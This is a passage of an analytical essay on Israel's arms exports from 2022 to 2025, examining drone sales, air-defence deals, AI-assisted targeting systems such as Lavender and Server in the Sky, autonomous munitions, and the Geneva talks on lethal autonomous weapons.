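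| Year | All contracts | Drone share | Drones | Missile and air-defence share | Missiles and air defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12.5bn | 25% | $3.1bn | 19% | $2.4bn |
| 2023 | $13.1bn | 4% | $0.52bn | 36% | $4.7bn |
| 2024 | $14.8bn | 1% | $0.15bn | 48% | $7.1bn |
| 2025 | $19.2bn | 4% | $0.77bn | 29% | $5.6bn |

Drone contracts fell by three quarters between 2022 and 2025, while contracts for everything else almost doubled, from $9.4 billion to $18.4 billion. Those years include the war in which Israel's drones got more combat use and publicity than ever before. If combat use were the main reason drones sell, drone contracts should not have fallen so sharply.

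These figures cover signed contracts, not deliveries or payments, and a few large deals can change a year's result. The ministry also rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the 1% for 2024 could be anything from about $75 million to $220 million. But rounding can't explain the fall from $3.1 billion.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as a drone. The ministry doesn't say where it puts loitering munitions, which could go under missiles or ammunition. In autumn 2025 UVision and an American partner closed a $982 million deal to supply loitering munitions to the US Army, according to Dean Shmuel Elmas of the newspaper Globes. That is more than the whole drone category for the year, so the ministry must have put the deal in another category, counted only part of it or left it for a later year. Adding the full amount to the 2025 drone figure would give about $1.75 billion, which would be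 a real recovery but still far below the 2022 figure.

Diplomacy may explain much of the 2022 peak. Lappin and Binnie's *Israel announces surge in defence exports to Arab countries* reports that sales to the three Arab countries in the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised relations with Israel from 2020, rose from $853 million in 2021 to $2.96 billion in 2022. Drones made up a quarter of all contracts that year, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023). In 2023 the Accords countries' share fell to 3%, or about $0.4 billion, according to the ministry's *For the Third Consecutive Year, Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2024). Their purchases and the drone category therefore each fell by about $2.6 billion that year. This could be a coincidence, because the ministry doesn't break down its regional figures by product.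 But if Arab governments did buy most of those drones, a change in relations with Israel made the purchases possible, whatever the buyers thought of the aircraft's record.

Drone contracts collapsed in 2023, the year after the censor's ban ended, when makers had become freer to advertise strikes. The Gaza war began more than nine months into the year, so it can't have caused most of the fall, and an analyst can't fairly cite the fall as proof that Gaza put drone buyers off.

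### Other reasons for the boom

Air-defence sales account for much of the growth up to 2024. Breaking Defense (2024) puts Germany's 2023 purchase of Arrow 3, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles, at $3.6 billion, while Globes' *Israeli defense cos signed record export orders in 2023* gives $3.5 billion. Even at the lower price, this contract made up about three quarters of the year's missile and air-defence total. Without it, 2023 contracts would have totalled about $9.6 billion, well below the 2022 figure.

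Peled calls the Arrow deal the largest in Israel's history. Breaking Defense's *Israel's defense exports reach record $19 billion in 2025* lists Arrow 3 among the systems that Israel first used in the wars since October 2023. A government takes many months to choose and negotiate such a system, so Germany probably chose Arrow 3 before it had shot anything down in combat. Its performance against Iran may well have persuaded some later buyers of Israeli air defence. That would support the link Katz draws between war and exports, but it does little to support Loewenstein's argument, since intercepting Iranian missiles is not use on Palestinians.

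Germany was buying while most of Europe was rearming against Russia. European states more than trebled their arms imports between 2016–20 and 2021–25, according to *Global arms flows jump nearly 10 per cent as European demand soars* (2026), a release by George and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Israel became the seventh-largest exporter, with 4.4% of the world total, and Germany took 21% of what it delivered. These figures measure the volume of major arms delivered, so they can't be compared directly with SIBAT's dollar figures. George and colleagues add that Israel's exports grew despite increasing reluctance to buy from it because of civilian deaths in Gaza.

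Some of that reluctance may be for show. Semion Dukhan of Israel Weapon Industries told the Associated Press that his customers include countries that have publicly said they won't buy Israeli arms. He wouldn't name them, and he has a commercial interest in making the claim.

European demand is a much better explanation for the 2024 export figures than for those of 2025. In 2025, Europe's share of contracts fell from 54% to 36%, and the value of its contracts fell from about $8 billion to $6.9 billion, while the total for all regions grew by $4.4 billion. About three quarters of that growth came from observation and optronics (cameras, sights and similar sensors), which rose from $0.9 billion to $4.2 billion. A handful of contracts could account for this rise. Elbit announced a $2.3 billion contract in November 2025 without naming the customer or the product.

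Not all officials give Katz's explanation either. Yair Kulas, the head of SIBAT, attributed the 2025 total to many countries' higher defence budgets and their interest in Israel's industry. Amir Baram, the ministry's director general, listed military successes among the causes but also credited a reform that cut regulation and opened new markets. The reform can't explain much of the earlier growth, because in November 2025 Israel Hayom (2025) was still describing simpler licensing and a longer list of approved countries as plans. It could matter more from 2026.

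Wartime production may be one reason drone exports were weak after 2023. The ministry says factories worked around the clock for Israel's army while also filling foreign orders. Hever, in Phenomenal World's *From Domination to Extermination* (2025), reports that exports fell from 79% of Elbit's sales in early 2023 to 58% in late 2024 as Israeli orders grew. He adds that Israeli dealers were trading drones and other advanced equipment for shells and explosives. An overstretched factory might well turn away foreign drone customers. But interceptor makers signed record contracts under the same pressure, and most of 2023 had passed before the war started.

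Foreign competition fits the timing better. Amit Katz admits that Chinese drones are very cheap and very reliable, and his main argument against them is that the buyer doesn't know what is inside. Turkey's exports of major arms grew by 122% between the two five-year periods and China's by 11%. Those figures cover everything from ships to missiles, so they don't measure how many drone orders Israel lost. If Turkish companies took customers from Israel by publicising their own drones' strikes, then a combat record does help sell drones, but Israel is no longer the only country that can offer one.

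The Jerusalem Post's *Israel projects $100 billion in defense exports over next five years* reports that Nir Weingold, the ministry's budget chief, was still confident on 2 December 2026 that demand for operationally proven technology would grow exponentially. He predicted that Israel would sell $100 billion of arms over five years, which averages $20 billion a year, only about 4% more than in 2025.

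### The failure of 7 October

Loewenstein told Jewish Currents that the Hamas attack exposed "the fallacy of the laboratory". Israel had spent billions on surveillance technology around Gaza, which failed within minutes. Yet sales grew. Anti-Capitalist Resistance's *Gaza war offers the ultimate marketing tool for Israeli arms companies*, a republished January 2024 article by Sophia Goodfriend, observed that the reckoning was already over and that the industry's recovery was partly due to a worldwide boom.

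The growth in total sales is poor evidence that buyers overlooked the failure at the Gaza border. Much of the new money went on air defence, and a government worried about Russian missiles has little reason to care how the border fence performed. Observation and optronics is a better test because it is the category closest to the border cameras, although it covers many other products. Contracts in that category rose slightly in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so if the failure put buyers off at all, it didn't do so for long.

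Perhaps buyers blamed the officers rather than the equipment. Hever cites leaked army investigations which found that commanders had dismissed the possibility of an attack, and a customer who believes those findings can still trust the cameras. But that customer should be equally careful about crediting equipment when an operation succeeds. Katz credits it readily, and if buyers do the same while excusing the failures, they are paying at least partly for Israel's reputation.

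## How automated the weapons are, and what their spread would mean

Most of what Loewenstein describes involves a person, although the "automated killing machines" he wants countries to reject sound like weapons that kill without anyone deciding to. In their 2025 interview, after Hedges suggested that there was no human decision, Loewenstein said that Israel fed years of intelligence about Gaza's people into an AI system that produced targets, and that someone then spent perhaps 15 to 20 seconds on each one before saying yes or no. He added that there has never been an open investigation of how the system works.

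The best-known program of this kind is Lavender, which marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. *Israel’s AI drones hoover up info to prioritise which Palestinians to kill* (Glenton, 2026) quotes a 2024 +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had picked a name. *Elbit Systems’ drones, using AI and mass surveillance*, a post defending the British protest group Palestine Action, estimates a 10% error rate for such targeting. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people who shouldn't be on it. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in under six hours.

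Supporters of military AI say it will make strikes more precise and spare civilians. Loewenstein says in *AI-warfare isn’t saving civilian lives* that he has seen "literally no evidence for that". He told Hedges that his sources in Israel described the aim as mass destruction, and according to the podcast *Computer Says Kill*, he thinks precision warfare is "just performative" for Israel. If he is right about the aim, better software would not have saved many people. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the related argument that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

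Lavender sorts records about people, and an army could attack the people on its list with a fighter jet as easily as with a drone. Lavender is important evidence about how Israel fought in Gaza, but it doesn't show how automated any exported aircraft is.

### Server in the Sky

The evidence is better for the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900. The newspaper Haaretz obtained internal Israeli army documents about both drones, which Omer Benjakob reported on 5 June 2026. The documents describe a system called Server in the Sky, an onboard computer whose software analyses data from the drone's cameras and other sensors. It detects and classifies possible targets, then either keeps tracking them or passes them to a command centre, pilots or troops on the ground.

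The software also hands a drone's surveillance task to another drone if cloud blocks the first one's view or it has to dodge an anti-aircraft missile. Kikar HaShabbat's *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), a Hebrew summary of the Haaretz report, adds that the fleet was flying at five times its usual intensity and had become a central "target generator" in Gaza and Lebanon. It also describes Spectro, a system that works with Server in the Sky to find and intercept hostile drones from Syria and Lebanon. Automation is less worrying for interceptions because nobody is on board the target.

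Some of the drones carry a set of ten cameras that can film about 80 square kilometres at once, close to a quarter of the Gaza Strip. If someone fires a rocket from a yard, analysts can run the recording backwards and trace the truck that delivered the rocket to where it came from, even though nobody was watching the truck at the time. The cameras support Loewenstein's claim that Israel exports a method of control, and they support it better than the missiles do, because a police force could use the same kind of recording to find out where everyone at a demonstration lives.

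Haaretz could not establish how far the automation goes. The documents mention "AI-based recommendations and decisions", and the camera system has "gatekeepers", which in computing can mean filters that determine what information to pass on and whether to trigger an action or notify a human. The action might be pointing a camera or something more serious. Benjakob wrote that a human was "clearly in the loop". The Palestine Action post casts doubt on this and suggests that human oversight may have disappeared in some cases, but nothing it quotes describes software firing a missile.

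Other accounts of the Hermes drones also describe people operating them. Egozi's *AI-Powered Hermes 900 Hunts Iranian Missile Launchers In 24/7 U.S.-Israeli Operation* describes crews using automatic target detection over Iran. Ynet reported in September 2026 that the drone force had set up a direct link between operators in control stations and troops on the ground. On this evidence, a Hermes with Server in the Sky combines automatic target recognition with human approval.

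The army told Haaretz that it uses AI only as an aid, and that its directives require a person to assess every strike individually. That person must consider what the target is, weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm, and look for feasible precautions. These are the right questions under the laws of war, and answering them carefully would be a real safeguard. But the army was describing its rules, not how officers follow them, and the reports on Lavender suggest that officers sometimes gave these questions very little thought. Individual review also doesn't address Ben Daniel's objection, which is about the cumulative effect of thousands of approvals.

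It is even less clear whether foreign buyers get the software. Elbit says it has exported its drones to at least 20 countries, and press reports name Azerbaijan, Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland, the Philippines, Thailand and Singapore among the buyers of some of its systems. Glenton concludes from other countries' use of the same drones that Palestine is a laboratory for killing technology with global implications. But Server in the Sky is an add-on, and a customer can own a Hermes 900 without it. Elbit and the Defence Ministry declined to comment on the Haaretz report.

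Al Manassa's *Leaked files reveal Elbit arms deals with UAE, report says* (2026) describes another set of documents, leaked from Elbit, about talks on selling the United Arab Emirates dozens of large drones along with intelligence and electronic warfare systems. A buyer of such equipment might well want onboard analysis too, but only the equipment list in a contract would show whether it was included. Even if it was, the software might perform badly at first, since a program trained to recognise vehicles in Gaza could struggle over a rainforest or a snowfield.

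### Weapons that need less intelligence

The most autonomous weapons in the Israeli catalogue do not have the most advanced software. A munition that homes in on radar signals, such as IAI's Harpy, can work without a camera or anything that people would now call AI. Its crew loads a list of the kinds of signal that enemy radars emit and sends the weapon to an area, where it compares the signals it detects with the list and dives on a match. Nobody chooses the particular radar it hits, so it meets the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. A Hermes drone does not meet that definition if a person approves each strike.

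Radar homing is fairly safe for civilians in one respect, because a farm truck doesn't emit the signal of an air-defence radar. But a munition guided only by radar signals can't detect whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a block of flats. The Harop's added camera lets an operator check, if the crew uses the mode that requires a person to approve the attack.

Elbit's SkyStriker flies itself to a target that an operator has designated. If one hits a tent full of civilians, somebody chose the tent deliberately, somebody mistook it for something else, or the munition missed. An investigator would need the operator's recording to tell which happened, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent a deliberate strike or a mistaken identification.

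Loewenstein's list of weapons includes quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) fitted with machine guns. On his website, he also quoted a Middle East Eye report about a weapon system, made jointly with an Indian company, that turns machine guns and assault rifles into "computerised killing machines". "Computerised" could cover anything from a better gunsight to a gun that picks its own targets. Treating all of these as one kind of machine makes it harder to see who is responsible when one kills a civilian.

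### What combat use proves

The Israeli officers who praised their drones' "surgical" precision in August 2022 gave the number of sorties and flying hours. A reader would need to know how many strikes there were and how many killed a bystander to weigh that praise against Haaretz's count of civilian deaths.

"Precision" also covers two abilities, hitting what one aims at and choosing the right target. Israeli drones appear to be very good at the first. Military sources told Haaretz that drones had helped to hit militants only tens of metres from Israeli soldiers, according to Kikar HaShabbat, and an army wouldn't take that risk with a weapon that often missed. The missiles that struck the World Central Kitchen aid convoy also hit what the crew aimed at, but somebody had chosen the wrong target.

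The best argument that drones protect civilians is that they give people time to look before they strike. Forbidden Stories' *Death from above* cites the Israeli military researcher Liran Antebi, who found that drones made it possible to call off air strikes in real time during the 2021 campaign in Gaza when civilians were in danger. This is an advantage over a jet that drops its bomb and leaves, but it depends on someone watching and being willing to stop the strike. Automation could help by giving the crew more time to study each target, but an army that uses it to attack more targets per hour loses much of that benefit.

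Some of the most serious allegations involve weapons fired by operators nearby. NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) collected accounts from more than a dozen witnesses over five months. Adeeb Shaqfa said he was walking with his son Saher in Rafah on the quiet afternoon of 31 May 2024 when a quadcopter shot Saher and then the people who tried to help. Israel's army said it was unaware of the incident. Witnesses can describe who was shot and what was overhead, but they can't know what the operator saw or was ordered to do.

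In July 2025, +972 Magazine reported that troops were using Chinese-made drones to drop grenades on Palestinians in areas the army had ordered them to leave. Soldiers said they deliberately targeted civilians so that others would "learn" not to return. These were different drones from the ones NPR's witnesses described, so the soldiers' testimony doesn't confirm Shaqfa's account. It does show that human control of a drone doesn't protect civilians if the operator means to hit them.

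In *Lethal Precision Without Accountability*, a study for Brown University's Costs of War project, Syed, Bryant and colleagues (2026) examine quadcopters that carry semi-automatic firearms. They acknowledge the argument that such precise weapons could in theory reduce civilian harm, but say that Israel's operations in Gaza have raised serious concerns about civilian casualties. Bystanders should be easier to avoid with a small drone that can follow one person down a street than with a large bomb. For the same reason, when the drone shoots someone who was plainly unarmed, an army can't easily blame the death on the size of the blast.

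None of this is a test as an engineer or a doctor would use the word. To find out whether target-recognition software reduces mistakes, an air force would need to compare strikes with and without it against similar targets, decide beforehand what counted as a mistake, and have someone independent find out who died. It would also have to count failures that were not captured on video, such as a launcher the software failed to detect or a drone that lost its radio link and crashed. In Gaza, the army that chose the targets also holds the recordings, and neither the army nor the manufacturers have published failure rates.

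Buyers mostly hear about successes. According to The Jerusalem Post, Elbit's representative at a drone conference in Tel Aviv said that the Hermes 900 had located Iranian ballistic missile launchers and helped to strike mobile air defences, radars and ammunition sites. This is useful information, because Iran is a much harder opponent for a slow aircraft than Hamas, and the drones would have had to survive there long enough to find the launchers. But a buyer would also want to know how many drones Israel lost, how many launchers the drones missed and how many decoys they reported as real.

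Failures are harder to hide in peacetime. In July 2026, CTech reported that a Hermes 900 built in India under the name Drishti-10 had crashed, the second accident in 18 months. The Indian Navy still planned to acquire ten more. Two accidents are too few to give a crash rate, and the cause could as easily be local manufacturing or maintenance as Elbit's design. But they show that a combat record in one country guarantees little about an aircraft that another country builds and flies.

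### The buyers' own wars

Loewenstein fears that buyers also learn from Israel how to get away with killing civilians, but the wars they have fought with Israeli loitering munitions don't support this very well. In the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Harops to attack Armenian forces, which had air defences and artillery that it wanted to destroy. It didn't need to get that idea from Israel, and it also flew Turkish armed drones in the 2020 war.

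India's use was similar. On 8 May 2025, Pakistan's army said it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops sent by India, and India said it had knocked out an air-defence system at Lahore. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate. If both claims were roughly true, India lost many munitions but still achieved its aim, which a buyer might consider a good result for weapons that destroy themselves anyway. A salesperson could then cite a combat record from a war between two nuclear-armed states without mentioning Palestinians.

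These cases look like ordinary arms proliferation, in which a state with a military problem buys whatever seems likely to solve it. Israel is only one supplier. Iran, for instance, has provided Russia with attack drones.

The clearest reports of drones attacking people without human control come from Russia and Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, apparently in mid-2024. Drones in a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. The report came out two years later, and the journal treats it as unconfirmed.

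On 6 July 2026, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that their operators could no longer control. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, the Russians had trained the drones to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded close to three people running for shelter, killing Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, though he says the civilians were not the target. He thinks treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime.

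Both armies have a strong motive for this, because the enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that doesn't need the link can carry on. They would have that motive even without Israeli exports or advertising.

Loewenstein's argument is stronger when applied to governments that use surveillance on people they already control. A system that films a quarter of Gaza and lets analysts trace anyone's movements would be valuable to a government facing protests or an insurgency, even if it never fired a missile. Israel's experience is more relevant to such a government than Russia's or Ukraine's. But supporting the argument would require evidence of a buyer that has received the system and used it that way, and the public reports on Server in the Sky don't identify one.

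### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The latest expert group worked from 2024 to 2026. In March 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgently needed. The 128 states involved were discussing a non-binding text that required consensus, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters.

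They did agree on a report on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final version was "significantly watered down", but that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty. By August 2026, the campaign counted over 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

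Half is not enough under a consensus rule, which gives every party, including Israel, a veto. Israel did not block the September report, so it was evidently willing to accept a weakened, non-binding text, but this doesn't show that it would accept a treaty. A treaty without Israel, Russia and the other main producers would have little direct effect on the weapons in this dispute, though it might make some of their customers more careful.

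The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The last obvious chance to start negotiating one in time was the convention's review conference, listed for 16 to 20 November in Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. CNA reported that governments agreed that month to more talks.

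Even a binding treaty might not cover much of what worries Loewenstein. The expert group's draft would cover a radar-homing munition, and probably the drones over Zaporizhzhia. It would not cover a quadcopter controlled by a soldier, or a Hermes drone whose crew approves each strike, however quickly, from a software-generated list.
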